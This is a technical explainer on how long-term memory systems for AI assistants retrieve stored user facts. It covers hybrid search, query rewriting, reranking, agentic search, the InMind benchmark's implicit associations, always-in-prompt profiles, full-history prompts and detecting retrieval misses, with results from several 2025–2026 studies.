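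Reciprocal rank fusion can even turn a hit into a miss, because it favors memories that appear on both the dense and keyword lists. A memory that ranks 60th on both scores 2/120 = 0.0167, which beats a memory that ranks first in dense retrieval and shares no word with the question (1/61 = 0.0164). If each search returns 20 results, every memory on both lists outranks every memory on only one. If the cashew sentence ranks 9th in dense retrieval for "Do I have any food allergies?" and is missing from the keyword list, ten mediocre matches that contain "food" or "allergies" and appear on both lists would push it out of the top 10.

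The simplest protection is to pass on the top 10 memories from each list, at most 20 in total, which keeps every target that dense retrieval found. A smaller constant also helps, but mostly for memories at the very top of one list.

*Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and hybrid search on 100 LongMemEval questions, using a 768-dimension embedder and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer model. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

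| Type of question | Questions | Dense only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that had changed | 16 | 36.3 | 63.0 |
| Facts the user stated once | 14 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| Dates and order of events | 26 | 28.7 | 34.4 |
| Facts spread over several sessions | 27 | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Things the assistant said | 11 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| Preferences | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| All | 100 | 36.5 | 44.2 |

Liu, He and colleagues attribute the large gains to key terms, such as job titles and place names, that the question shares with the memory. The groups are small, so the losses of two or three points may be due to chance. The preference questions, which probably share the fewest words with their targets, scored close to zero either way. However, F1 is a poor measure for these questions because their reference describes a good answer instead of giving one.

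The gain from hybrid search over lexical search alone also depends on the questions. *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested merged rankings on 150 LongMemEval-S questions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Merging put the right result first only 0.67 percentage points more often than BM25 (interval −2.67 to +4.00), because these questions share many words with their answers. On LoCoMo, with the same embedder, Huang, Tong and Xia found that the top 5 results included the right part of the conversation for 59.0% of questions with dense retrieval, 61.1% with BM25 and 70.6% with the two merged.

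### Change the question before searching

If the question's vector is too far from that of the fact it should find, a language model can write a different text to search with, one whose vector is closer. This adds a model call before the search.

The simplest method rewrites the question and searches with only the rewrite. "Do I have any food allergies?" might become "foods that made me ill or sent me to hospital", which is probably closer to the cashew sentence. If the rewrite drops a name from the question, the search can miss a target that the original would have found.

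A safer method keeps the original question and adds other versions, such as "Have I ever reacted badly to something I ate?" and "Am I allergic to nuts?" The system searches with each one, and the target needs to be close to only one of them. Merging the results with reciprocal rank fusion would favour memories that appear in every search, such as the one about hay fever, over a target that appears in only one. Scoring each memory by its best match, as for a fact with several keys, avoids this.

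In MemPro, the language model writes separate queries for each kind of search, with short keywords for BM25 and short natural-language questions for the embedder.

The third method, HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), searches with an invented answer. The language model might write, "Yes, I'm allergic to nuts. They gave me a bad reaction." Nobody expects this to be true. It is useful because it is a statement about a food and a reaction, so it looks more like a stored memory than the question does. Gao and colleagues, who introduced HyDE in 2022, averaged the vectors of several invented texts with the question's own:

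v = (q + h₁ + … + hₙ) / (n + 1)

Averaging moves the search point part of the way from the question towards the guesses. In a two-dimensional example, the question points at 0°, the target is 60° to one side, and a competing memory is 40° to the other. The similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Search vector | Similarity to target | Similarity to competing memory |
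|---|---|---|
| Question alone (0°) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Good guess alone (50°) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Question and good guess averaged (25°) | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Bad guess alone (−30°) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Question and bad guess averaged (−15°) | 0.26 | 0.91 |

A good guess moves the target ahead of the competing memory, but a bad one leaves it further behind than no guess would. Keeping the question in the average limits both the gain from a good guess and the harm from a bad one.

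The language model has no information about this user, so it can only guess from general knowledge. That works fairly well for allergies, because there are few common ones and nuts are among them. If the model guesses milk, the search moves towards memories about dairy. General knowledge is almost no help with "What did I name my boat?", and an invented name is as likely to retrieve a memory about a person as one about the boat. Searching separately with several different guesses is safer than using only one.

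A rewrite can also be limited to phrases the store already contains. MGMem breaks the question into phrases and looks for each one among the phrases in past conversations. If it finds no exact match, it uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to pick the most similar phrases, looking first at those that occur alongside the person the question is about. In an earlier single run, the full system scored 74.85% on LoCoMo, and removing the person-specific step lowered that by 6.1 points.

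A wrong guess does the most harm when later searches build on it. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Its first search returned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it. The agent then searched for Nell's wife and never reached the passage about Frederick Douglass and Helen Pitts Douglass, although it was in the collection.

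### Re-sort a longer list

An embedder turns a memory into a vector before anyone asks a question. A reranker processes the question and the memory together and scores the pair, so it can connect hospital treatment after eating cashews to a question about allergies. Rerankers are usually cross-encoders, which are models trained to score pairs of texts. A cross-encoder cannot compute its scores in advance, so it has to run once for each memory when the question is asked. That is practical for a shortlist of 50 or 100 memories, but usually too slow for a whole store.

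The system therefore retrieves a long list, reranks it and passes on the best few. This keeps the prompt short and avoids most of the distraction that a larger k brings. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version of this design. Its system runs dense retrieval, BM25, a search along links between memories and a search by date, merges the four lists by reciprocal rank fusion, and reranks the result with a cross-encoder.

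Reranking cannot add a memory to the list. If N is the length of the shortlist, then:

recall at k after reranking ≤ recall at N before reranking

Huang, Tong and Xia report that on LoCoMo, dense retrieval put the right part of the conversation in the top 5 for 59.0% of questions and in the top 10 for 70.4%. A perfect reranker working on those ten results could raise the top-5 figure to 70.4%, but the other 29.6% of questions would still fail. A reranker could recover the cashew sentence, at rank 90, from a shortlist of 100 but not from one of 50.

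Rerankers also make mistakes. As the section on diagnosis described, the reranker in EverMemOS sometimes removed the target after the search had found it. A reranker trained mostly on web searches may fail to connect cashews with allergies, just as an embedder can. A language model is more likely to make the connection, and it can read a hundred one-sentence memories in a single prompt of about 2,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested a hybrid method that worked this way on a smaller scale.

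A tester can check the search and the reranker separately by logging the target's rank before and after reranking. If the target was not on the shortlist, a better reranker won't help.

### Let an agent search several times

An agent can read the first results, decide what is missing and search again with other words. Li, Zhang and colleagues built such a system, REFIND, on unedited chat logs, with no extracted facts and no vectors. It works as follows:

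1. A language model writes keywords, and BM25 returns the five best turns (a user message with its reply).
2. The system adds the two turns before and after each result, and skips sessions that it has already shown.
3. The model saves anything that may be useful and searches again, up to four times in all.
4. A separate call answers from the saved notes.

Keyword search suits an agent because the agent can see which words found something. For the allergy question, a first search for "food" and "allergic" might return the memories about spicy food and the nephew. A second search for "nuts", "reaction" and "hospital" would find the cashew sentence through the word "hospital". But the agent has to come up with that word and search again, and it may stop after the first search because it already has a memory about an allergy.

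In August 2026, using GPT-5 mini for both searching and answering, REFIND got 93.2% of the 50 LongMemEval-S questions right, averaged over five runs. When the agent could write only one search, accuracy was 84.7%. On the 15 questions with longer histories, the two scores were 89.3% and 68.9%. Removing the neighbouring turns hurt as much as limiting the agent to one search, lowering the score on the 50 questions to 84.0%. An agent that searched repeatedly but lacked the neighbouring turns, the skipping and the other chat-specific features scored 78.7%, lower than the single-search agent that had them.

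Repeated search takes time. REFIND made about five language-model calls per question, compared with two for the single search. In its later timed runs it took about 41 seconds, compared with 14.5. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a commercial system that runs three searching agents at once, each on a different kind of memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a median of 15.8 seconds and cost about 3 cents per question. Switching to DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered the cost to about a fifth of a cent and reduced accuracy on LongMemEval from 95.2% to 92.2%.

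To avoid this overhead, their system first uses a small model to decide whether a message needs memory. Such a gate can also cause misses. "Can I have some of this trail mix?" looks like a question about trail mix, and if the gate skips the search, nothing later in the system can find the cashew sentence.

Three of these studies measured what each kind of search contributes by removing one and leaving the rest unchanged. All three systems search repeatedly.

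| Study | Questions | Answer model | Both kinds | Without dense | Without lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 1,386 from LoCoMo | GPT-4o mini | 84.93% | 82.57% | 72.25% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 1,386 from LoCoMo | Qwen3-30B | 77.85% | 75.67% | 65.44% |
| Zhu and Wu | 500 from LongMemEval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% | 93.40% | 94.00% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 50 from LongMemEval-S | GPT-5 mini | 91.3% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
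| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 15 from LongMemEval-M | GPT-5 mini | 86.7% | 89.3% | 82.2% |

The MemPro result is the clearest. With bge-m3 as the embedder, removing BM25 lowered the score by more than 12 points with either answer model, and removing embeddings lowered it by just over 2. However, the system favours lexical search because its prompt for writing memories includes an instruction to keep names and terms the same as in earlier entries. It may also depend on BM25 more than a system built without it would, because a coding agent spent up to 15 rounds improving its prompts and code while all the searches were available.

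In Agent Zero Memory, using embeddings alone lowered the score by 1.2 points, or 6 questions out of 500 in a single run. Replacing the whole search with an exact-string search lowered it by 1.6 points, or 8 questions. When such different methods score almost the same, either the agents are making up for a weak search by trying more words, or the questions don't test the difference between the methods.

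BM25's lead in the raw chat logs is smaller than it looks. Accuracy on the 50 questions varied by several points between runs, and 1.9 points is about one question. On the 15 questions, a single answer moves the score by 6.7 points. The paper also reports results for GPT-4o mini with a single search on 300 LongMemEval questions, where dense retrieval with text-embedding-3-large scored 50.3% and BM25 scored 45.3%.

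### Keep a list of what is still missing

An agent can fail to retrieve a fact because the search cannot find it or because the agent never searched for it. Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by giving an agent a checklist. Their system, ExecutionRAG, does one search, then splits the question into smaller questions and marks each as open or answered. Each later search targets an open question, and the agent may give its final answer only when none is left or its search budget runs out. ExecutionRAG used the same search tools, passages and model (GPT-4o mini) as an ordinary agent, A-RAG, so A-RAG's search tools could also have found any passage that only ExecutionRAG retrieved.

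They ran both on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and gave each wrong answer one cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Ordinary agent | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The search never found a needed passage | 382 | 234 |
| Faulty reasoning, or an item closed too early | 52 | 138 |
| The agent abstained | 36 | 70 |
| The answer contained the right words but the grader rejected it | 81 | 91 |
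| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

The first row fell by 148, but the total fell by only 18. The agent with the checklist found more evidence, but then more often answered too soon or abstained. The extra abstentions may be an improvement in a memory system, where a wrong answer about an allergy is worse than no answer.

Part of the drop in the first row comes from how Wei and colleagues labelled the failures. When the checklist agent marked an item as answered without the passage it needed, they counted this as faulty reasoning. The ordinary agent has no checklist, so they counted the same mistake as a missing passage. They acknowledge that this affects the comparison. If all 138 cases in the second row were of this kind, the checklist agent would have had 372 failures with a missing passage, only 10 fewer than the ordinary agent. The real reduction is between 10 and 148.

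With the first embedder, the checklist raised accuracy from 44.9% to 50.2% in the main comparison. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, missing-passage cases fell from 383 to 274, but accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. On the MuSiQue questions, the checklist nearly doubled the cost per question with the first embedder, from 0.34 to 0.64 cents.

These questions were about Wikipedia, where each step tends to show what to look for next. The idea should also work for memory questions that need several facts, such as "Can everyone coming on Friday eat this?" The agent could list the guests and search for each one's diet. It helps less with "Do I have any food allergies?", which has only one part, so the agent would mark it as answered as soon as it found something plausible.

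*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) describes a related approach for conversations, in which a small trained model uses the evidence already found to choose each new query.

### Few benchmark questions are fully reworded

Lexical search does so well in these studies partly because the questions often share wording with the stored text. Huang, Tong and Xia found that 84 of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions they used (5.5%) had no phrase, apart from the names of the people involved, that exactly matched one in the store. The count is rough because a match anywhere in the store was enough, even if the target memory did not contain the phrase. The study of merged rankings found that LongMemEval-S questions also share many words with their answers.

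On those 84 questions, MGMem beat the ordinary hybrid search by 13.1 points, compared with 8 to 10 points on the other groups. Its method of looking for similar phrases therefore seems to help most when exact word matching fails, but 84 questions have little effect on an average over 1,540.

The effect of removing dense retrieval depends on how many questions are fully reworded. Suppose that removing it turns correct answers into wrong ones on half of the fully reworded questions and has no effect on all other questions. If 5.5% of questions are fully reworded, accuracy falls by 2.7 points, close to the 2.4 that Liu, Wang and colleagues measured on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini. If 40% are, it falls by 20 points. So dense retrieval could be essential for users who rarely repeat their own words, even though removing it caused only small losses in the ablations.

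The mix of questions can also reverse the ranking of the two methods. In an invented example, lexical search finds the target for 95% of questions that share a key word with it and 10% of those that don't, while dense retrieval finds it for 80% and 60%.

| Share of questions fully reworded | Lexical recall | Dense recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.8% | 79.0% |
| 23% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| 40% | 61.0% | 72.0% |

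A team can fill in this table for its own system. The test described earlier gives recall for each type of wording. To find the share of each type, the team can take a sample of real questions from the logs and compare each one with its target memory. The sample should include questions that the system answered wrongly or declined to answer, because leaving them out would make reworded questions look rarer than they are.

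## Facts that no search on the question would find

Some questions depend on a stored fact that they don't ask about, however they are worded. Suppose a user once wrote "I have a tree nut allergy" and later asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but a search based on the recipe request may miss a memory about health.

*Keep It InMind* prints the replies of one system, xMemory, in this situation. It used text-embedding-3-large as the embedder and GPT-5 mini as the answer model. When asked directly about the allergy, xMemory named tree nuts and listed almonds, cashews and walnuts as foods to avoid. When asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour. It also suggested a mango filling, apparently because the search had returned a memory about the user's love of mangoes.

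When a search misses a memory because of paraphrase, a tester can find it by asking the same question in the stored words. The macaron request can't be reworded this way. "Am I allergic to tree nuts?" would find the memory, but it is a different question, and you have to know what goes into a macaron to think of asking it. "Can I have some of this trail mix?", from the earlier test of the cashew memory, has the same problem.

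### The assumption behind the search

Written as functions, the search and the answer are:

retrieved = Retrieve(M; q, θ), and then answer = LLM(q, retrieved)

This design depends on an assumption that *Keep It InMind* calls the "retrieval hypothesis". If answering a question q requires a memory m, then some choice of the search settings θ (the embedder, index, scoring rule and so on) will retrieve m from the store M, using a relevance score computed from q alone.

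Taken literally, the hypothesis is always true, because Retrieve could have a language model read every memory alongside the question. That would give up the speed that is the reason for searching, so the researchers count only efficient similarity computations. In that form, they argue, the hypothesis fails for what they call implicit associations. A memory and a question form one if they meet three conditions:

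1. Necessity: a safe, correct or appropriate answer requires the memory.
2. Semantic distance: the two texts are far apart in wording, vector and topic.
3. Knowledge bridge: some piece of outside knowledge connects them.

A user might mention owning a cat and weeks later ask whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, but neither message contains that fact. The answer model could probably supply it, though only after the search has chosen which memories the model receives.

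### How InMind was built

InMind is designed to distinguish a retrieval miss from two other causes of a wrong answer: a fact the system never stored and a bridge the model lacks.

Four language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 3,380 passages sampled from public documents, such as US guidance on food allergens, workplace safety, travel rules for immigrants and product recalls, and wrote 1,000 candidate tasks. Each task has a message in which the user states a personal fact, a direct question about that fact, an indirect question whose answer should change because of it, and an explanation, taken from the source, of how the fact affects that answer. Under the instructions, the message and the indirect question could share only function words such as "the".

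The candidates then went through three filters. The first scored each pair with BM25 and the embedder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and discarded 700 candidates in which either method found an obvious match. A language model then removed facts that contradicted the background conversation, such as a cat in a household without pets. Finally, human experts checked that the bridge was correct and that it changed the answer. This left 113 tasks, and experts wrote 12 more, for 125 in total. No filter depended on how any memory system performed.

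To check the result with a different embedder, the researchers used BGE-small-en-v1.5 to test whether questions were more similar to their target memories than to the other stored texts. They ran the test on InMind, LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo-Plus, a variant of LoCoMo with less obvious cues. InMind was the only dataset where the target memories were no closer to the questions than the other texts were.

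In the test, every system processed the same 47 chat sessions. The personal fact came at the end of the ninth, so 38 sessions separated it from the questions. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers and judged them. For the main control, the researchers skipped the memory system and put the fact in the prompt with the indirect question, and GPT-5 mini applied it in 105 of the 125 tasks (84.0%).

### What the memory systems scored

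The table shows results from July 2026. The small embedder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384 numbers per vector) and the large one is text-embedding-3-large (3,072). "Direct recall" is the share of direct questions answered correctly with the large embedder. "Target recall" is the share of indirect questions for which the fact reached the prompt, and "applied" is the share for which the answer used the fact.

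| System | Direct recall | Target recall, small | Target recall, large | Applied, small | Applied, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dense retrieval, k = 5 | 97.6% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
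| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

The direct-recall column rules out lost facts as the main cause, and the 84.0% control rules out missing knowledge. The larger embedder raised target recall for every system, by 1.6 to 9.6 points, but at least 88% of the facts still did not reach the prompt. The researchers suggest that a larger embedder has picked up some outside knowledge, which may put grapefruit a little closer to the drugs it interacts with. This can happen only where the embedder's training texts connected the two.

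*Keep It InMind* also explains why A-RAG, an agent that could search up to fifteen times, did no better. A search for what might make lilies dangerous to this user finds nothing, because no stored fact resembles that question. "Does the user keep a cat?" would work, but the agent must first recall that lilies poison cats, and then pick cats from everything that lilies might harm. *Keep It InMind* ran A-RAG with its standard question-answering prompt and did not test an instruction to list possible hazards before searching, which might have helped.

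Agents also don't always search their memory. When the agents in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) had to decide for themselves whether to consult it, those using advanced memory systems did so in only 57.3% of sessions on average.

In most rows, the judge credited more answers with applying the fact than had it in the prompt. In one case, A-RAG's answer warned that macarons contain almonds and told the reader to be careful "if anyone has allergies", although nothing about the user's allergy had been retrieved. The scoring rule required the fact to be in the prompt, but the judge sometimes gave credit without it. An expert reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with 15, in each case because the judge had been too generous.

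When the judge looked only at the answer, the memory systems and plain retrieval gave the right warning 18.4–29.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the control. General knowledge therefore protects some users, though a generic warning at the end of a recipe is easy to miss.

### How far the figures carry

InMind's scores don't represent performance on ordinary indirect questions, because the first filter removed every task in which the search had an easy cue. It removed 70% of the candidates, even though the models that wrote them had been told to avoid shared words. Many real indirect questions probably contain some cue that a search can use. The tasks were also chosen partly because the small embedder had failed to match them, so the columns for the large embedder are fairer.

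A weaker objection is that GPT-5 mini both wrote the answers and judged them. A judge that favours its own answers would raise the control's score too, so this bias could hardly create a gap of 68 points.

A more important limitation is that InMind doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, so a system that added every conceivable caution to every reply would do well on it. Some of the expected cautions are also debatable. In one task, a user who has just accepted a job at Google asks about buying Apple stock, and the expected answer mentions a possible conflict of interest.

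### Keep chosen facts in every prompt

If the search cannot recognize the fact, the system can supply it before any question arrives:

answer = LLM(q, s)

The system keeps a text up to date and adds it to every prompt, whatever the question, so the model sees the allergy and the macarons together.

*Keep It InMind* tested a memory system that kept its facts in a single text file of at most 200 lines. After each session, GPT-5 mini rewrote the file, with instructions to store a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice or if the user would be upset or harmed if the assistant forgot it. Without an embedder or search, the system applied the relevant fact in 68.8% of the tasks, compared with 16.0% for the best search method, and answered 98.4% of the direct questions.

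The 98.4% result means the file must have contained the fact almost every time, because the file was the model's only source of information about the user. Most of the 15-point gap between 68.8% and 84.0% therefore came from the model not using the fact when other facts surrounded it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, found a similar problem with rules at work. In each of 20 scenarios, a user mentions a rule in passing, such as that every public endpoint (an address at which a web service accepts requests) needs a limit on request rates. Later the user asks for work that the rule covers, such as a new password-reset endpoint, without mentioning the rule. Their simple baseline system, BRIDGE, had the rule in its prompt in all 20 scenarios, which was easy to achieve because the history had ten sessions and BRIDGE retrieves ten blocks. It applied the rule only 35% of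 the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues then added a language-model call that copied any standing rules from the retrieved notes into a labelled block at the top of the prompt. In a separate run, this raised the score from 52.6% to 94.7%, while a call that wrote a general summary lowered it to 40.0%. With 20 scenarios, each success adds 5 points, so only the large difference is informative. That difference suggests a profile should be short, clearly labelled and near the top of the prompt.

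### Which facts earn a place

MemoryOS adds a user profile to every prompt, yet it scored 14.4% on InMind. It promotes memories based partly on how actively the conversation has returned to them, and people may mention an allergy only once. The 200-line file's rule, which selects facts based on what would happen if the assistant forgot them, works much better for an allergy. The rule also suits InMind unusually well because the researchers chose facts that change advice, so it might do less well on other kinds of question.

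One way to make the choice explicit is to estimate what a place in the profile is worth:

value = share of questions the fact affects × chance that the search misses it × harm of a miss

| Fact (all numbers invented) | Questions affected | Chance of a miss | Harm (0–100) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree nut allergy | 3% | 90% | 100 | 2.7 |
| Owns a cat | 1% | 80% | 50 | 0.4 |
| Flight to Lisbon on 3 May | 1% | 10% | 30 | 0.03 |
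| Likes spicy food | 5% | 40% | 1 | 0.02 |

Forgetting the flight would cause serious problems, but anyone who needs it will ask about the flight or Lisbon, so the system can rely on search to find it. The storage-time check described earlier gives a rough estimate of the chance of a miss, if some of its test questions are indirect. The other two columns are judgments, and they differ between a medical assistant and a coding agent.

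Any such rule leaves some facts out. If the cat isn't on the list, the system still fails on the lily question. *Keep It InMind* calls the choice of which facts to list "routing" and treats it as an unsolved problem.

### What the profile costs

A profile takes little space. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), profiles of about 12 facts added 306 tokens to each prompt. At that rate, 200 facts would take about 5,100 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for a whole store of 5,000 memories.

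Upkeep is riskier, because each rewrite can drop a fact. If each rewrite has a 99.5% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has an 83% chance of surviving 38 rewrites but only a 16% chance of surviving a year of daily ones. A size limit on the profile can also cause losses. *Ground Truth First* tested such a profile on simulated users, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the answer model. Accuracy on questions about the earliest facts fell from 96.3% after three weeks to 72.2% after nine, as newer entries pushed out old ones. A layered system, which rebuilt its profile from a complete store and also searched that store for each question, stayed at 100%. A safer design keeps the full store, marks critical facts as permanent and uses ordinary code to copy them into each new version of the profile, so that no model can drop them.

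An error in the profile affects every reply, whereas an error elsewhere in the store matters only when the search returns it. *Ground Truth First* planted 14 false claims in emails that the simulated users received. The profile-based system repeated 2 of them as fact. A graph-based system that recorded who made each claim repeated none, though 14 claims are too few to establish a difference.

The profile also exposes private information more widely. InMind's tasks include users who mention domestic violence or a pending immigration application. Search adds such a fact to the prompt when a question resembles it, whereas a profile sends it to the model with every request, including one for a pasta recipe, and it could appear in a reply that someone else reads. Partly for this reason, the researchers present the profile as a diagnostic and do not recommend deploying it. At a minimum, users should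 be able to see and delete the entries.

A model that always sees a risk may warn about it too often. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) measured this. In one example, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and later writes "I've arrived". The model should then mention the cello. In the control tasks, the user deals with the risk first, so the model should not mention it. Another set of tasks adds an unrelated request to the final message. The answer model was GPT-4.1, the embedder was text-embedding-3-small, and the conversations averaged 2,500 tokens.

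| What the model receives | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Plain retrieval | 68.9% | 27.9% | 62.6% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| A-MEM | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
| Letta-Sim | 75.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

Letta-Sim keeps a small core memory in every prompt. Its advantage over supplying the whole conversation was largest when the model also had another request to handle, but it also gave many more false alarms. Stronger reasoning had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning gave 98.2% of the needed reminders in the first column but correctly withheld them in only 43.9% of the controls. Anyone who adds a profile should therefore test it on questions for which the stored fact is irrelevant.

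Storing what the assistant should do along with the fact may be an easy improvement. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for a reminder to the user's original remark, GPT-4.1's score on tasks like the cello one rose from 57.4% to 100%. A memory that says "Warn the user about tree nuts in any food request" may therefore work better than "User has a tree nut allergy".

### Put the whole history in the prompt

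Putting the whole conversation history in the prompt avoids having to choose which parts to retrieve. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, November 2025) compared this approach with Mem0, using Gemini 2.5 models and histories of up to 300 conversations. One of its categories, implicit connections, contains 7,546 questions much like InMind's. For example, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks how to relax at the weekend. Accuracy on these questions was 63–82% with the whole history in the prompt, depending on its length, and 25–45% with Mem0.

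With the whole history in the prompt, the cost of an answer rose from about a tenth of a cent to 9 cents at 300 conversations, and the wait rose from 1–2 seconds to 23. Mem0 stayed below a fifth of a cent and took 3–7 seconds. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend using the whole history for the first 30 conversations and say it can work up to about 150. The model needs to be at least mid-sized. At 300 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.8% on implicit connections, Flash 63.5% and Flash Lite 39.8%.

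Pakhomov and colleagues also had a model read the history in blocks of ten conversations and extract what was relevant, and a second call answered from the extracts. This comes close to the literal version of the retrieval hypothesis, in which a language model reads everything. With Flash in both roles and 300 conversations, this method scored 70.8% on implicit connections that depended on one remark, compared with 63.5% when the model read the whole history at once. When the answer depended on two remarks, it scored 57.7%, compared with 65.5% for the whole history. The blocks can be read in parallel, so the wait is short, but each question needs 30 extra calls.

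Newer tests support giving the model the whole history when it is short. In *ContextFact* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 84.0% of questions correctly when given entire LoCoMo conversations of about 20,000 tokens, compared with 63.9% for plain retrieval and 62.1% for Mem0. The advantage disappears as histories grow. On LongMemEval, *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) reports 63.0% accuracy with the full history and 66.8% with a few selected turns, a difference that could be chance. The full history used 209 times as many tokens and cost 29 times as much. In the nine-week test in *Ground Truth First*, two judge models disagreed about whether the full transcript or the layered system was more accurate, and the layered system cost about half as much per question.

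Memory systems take time and money to run, so it is not always obvious whether they are cheaper than resending the full transcript. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), the fastest system tested needed 6.2 minutes to process one LongMemEval-S history, and A-Mem needed about 35 times as long. *Total Recall at What Cost?* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared three memory systems with resending the full transcript over conversations of up to 400 turns. The cheapest system started to save money within the first few dozen turns, and the most expensive never did.

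Most of these newer tests ask directly about the past, which is easier for a model with a long prompt than bringing up a relevant fact unprompted. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both tasks in the same conversations. When asked for the fact, it was right at least 98% of the time, even at 100,000 tokens. When it had to bring up the fact unprompted, its accuracy fell from over 90% in the shortest version to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode fell from 96% to 44%. Both models are older than the current best, but the gap between the two tasks is a reason to keep a short profile at the top of the prompt even when the whole history fits.

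### Retrieve by association

Some researchers have tried to make search find memories that don't resemble the question. *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning* (Wang, November 2026) proposes a method for finding past experiences that suggest a solution to a new problem. In one example, six households arrive at a food pantry at the same time. A useful memory describes a theatre that staggered coat collection, but memories about the pantry's paperwork share more words with the situation and push it out of the top 10 results.

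The method penalizes memories that share many words with the question:

score(m) = cos(q, m) − 3 if the BM25 score of m is above a set boundary, and cos(q, m) otherwise

Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so the penalty puts every memory with little shared wording ahead of every memory with a lot. Within each group, the embedder's ranking stays the same.

With BGE-base-en-v1.5 and ten results per question, this method found 21 of 24 relevant memories, while dense retrieval and reciprocal rank fusion found none. But the test favoured the method, because all 24 shared little wording with their questions. Choosing ten at random from the group without the penalty would have found about 13. In a larger shared library, the method found 13 of 50 and missed all six relevant memories that shared wording with the question, though BM25 found five of them. Wang therefore suggests running an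 ordinary search alongside it. The study covered four situations and two kinds of solution, using texts that a language model wrote. It did not test whether the retrieved memories improved any answers.

The method is unlikely to help with the macaron request. It still relies on the embedder to rank the useful memory above the other dissimilar ones, which the embedder did not do in InMind. Almost every memory in a personal store shares no words with the request, so penalizing the few that do would still leave the allergy among thousands of others.

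*Predictive Associative Memory* (Dury, 2026) trains a small model to learn which stored events occurred close together in time, so that one can bring back the other even if they have nothing else in common. In a simulation, when linked events looked nothing alike, the model placed 42.1% of them in the top 20, while cosine similarity found none. It recalled links only from situations it had already experienced. If a user's store has two entries from the same evening, "Tried macarons at Ana's wedding" and "Throat swelled up, spent the night in A&E", a later request for macarons would find the first by its wording and the second through the link in time. A system can get some of this benefit without training a model by returning the entries stored just before and after each result, as REFIND did with neighbouring turns.

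## Catching a miss before the answer goes out

Every test described so far requires a known right answer, which a running system does not have. The answer model cannot distinguish a missed fact from one that was never stored, but the software around it can also check the similarity scores, the rest of the store and the draft reply. These cannot prove that the search missed a fact, but they can help estimate how far to trust an answer. If the estimate is low, the system can search again, ask the user or decline to answer.

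### Similarity scores

The simplest way to catch a miss is to treat the search as failed when the best match scores below a cut-off, say 0.55. This works poorly because scores from different questions are not comparable. Suppose that in the six-memory store the question "When do I fly?" matches the Lisbon memory at 0.52. The best match for the allergy question was the hay-fever memory, at 0.58. Any cut-off high enough to reject the wrong hay-fever match also rejects the correct Lisbon one.

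The usual measure of a warning signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

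In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) used a search's best score to predict whether its top 25 results included any relevant document. They tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets in September 2026. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 on four datasets of ordinary questions and from 0.52 to 0.61 on BRIGHT's reasoning questions. They blame contrastive training, which they say gives high scores to documents on the right subject even when those documents fail the question's conditions.

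The gap between the best score and the k-th best does better:

gap = s₁ − s_k

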